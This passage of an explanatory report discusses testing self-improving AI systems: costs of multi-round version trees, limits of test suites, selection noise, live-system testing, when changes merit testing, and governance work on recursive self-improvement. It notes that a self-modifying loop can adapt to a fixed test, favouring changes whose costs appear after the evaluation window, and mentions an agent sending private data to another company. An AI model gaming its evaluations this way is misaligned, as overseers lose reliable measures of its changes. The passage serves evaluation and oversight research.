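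Looking further ahead multiplies the work. If the system makes five attempts from each version and continues for three rounds, it builds

$$5 + 25 + 125 = 155$$

versions, or 310 for both sides of a comparison. At the roughly $6 that Fu and colleagues paid to test one version on 50 Polyglot tasks, the tests alone would cost $1,860. A fourth round would raise the total to 1,560 versions and the cost to $9,360. Each tree also counts as only one run, because the designers compare its single best result. Repeating the three-round comparison five times would cost $9,300.

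The system could reduce the 155 versions to 15 by continuing only from the best one in each round, but it would lose the benefit of an archive.

### Unknown tasks, tuned systems and live changes

No finite list of future tasks can cover everything a system may have to do. Even a varied set of tests can fail to distinguish two rules, as Lu shows with a small example. One rule returns 1 if exactly one of a number's last two binary digits is 1. Another returns the third binary digit from the end. Both rules give 0, 1 and 1 for the numbers 3, 5 and 6, but they disagree on the number 1. Lu also proves that no general procedure can produce, for every pair of programs, a set of tests that would reveal a difference if there is one. If designers know that two programs differ, a search will eventually find a test that reveals the difference, though it may take a very long time.

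A system can also adapt to any test that stays the same. If a loop keeps changes that do well over the next three rounds, it will tend to favour changes whose costs appear in the fourth. Noise also inflates the winning score. Chen and colleagues calculate that the highest score among 100 equally good versions will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. The winning version therefore needs another test on tasks that the designers have not used to choose anything, and those tasks need replacing from time to time.

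Live systems are even harder to test. If an agent sends private data to another company, nobody can rerun events without that message to see what would have happened. Designers can first try a change in a simulation or release it to a small group, but both miss dependencies that form only after many people have used the change for months. If the company running the agent deleted the old notes before anyone thought of a successor test, it has no old version to test.

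### Which changes merit the expense

Most changes don't justify a large test. Suppose a test costs $C$, the change has a probability $p$ of causing an avoidable loss $L$, and the test would detect the problem with probability $q$. Ignoring false alarms, the test is worth running if

$$qpL > C.$$

With a 10% chance of a $50,000 loss and an 80% chance of detecting it, the designers could reasonably spend up to $4,000 on a test. For a prompt they can restore in a minute, the loss $L$ is close to zero.

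The $n/i$ model also supports testing only a few changes. If a system has made 100 changes, the first ten account for about 56% of the total work of undoing each change separately. Designers don't know in advance which early changes will last, but changes to infrastructure and to the acceptance test are good candidates for testing. A change that deletes data or model weights, or that people outside the company will rely on, is worth testing even if it happens late.

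It makes sense for the designers to start with the easiest checks, which are listing what will depend on the change and running a reversal drill on a copy of the system. If the change is easy to reverse, they may not need further tests. If it is hard to reverse, they can use paired histories to check whether it makes ordinary later work harder. They could also consider a successor test if the change affects how the system improves itself. If storing old data or adding a converter takes less work than testing, they should do that first.

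No laboratory, evaluator or institute appears to have published a rule or proposal in 2026 that requires tests of future costs. Chen and colleagues' reporting standard comes closest. It would require a study that claims to have produced a better improver to compare the old and new improvers from identical starting points with equal budgets, and to report the uncertainty of the result. But the standard is only a recommendation for research papers, and it wouldn't require this comparison from a company that claims only that its final system is better.

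The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is developing governance frameworks and control mechanisms for self-modifying AI in an $875,000 project with the Future of Life Institute (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Jackson considers which kinds of self-improving system need stronger safeguards in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".
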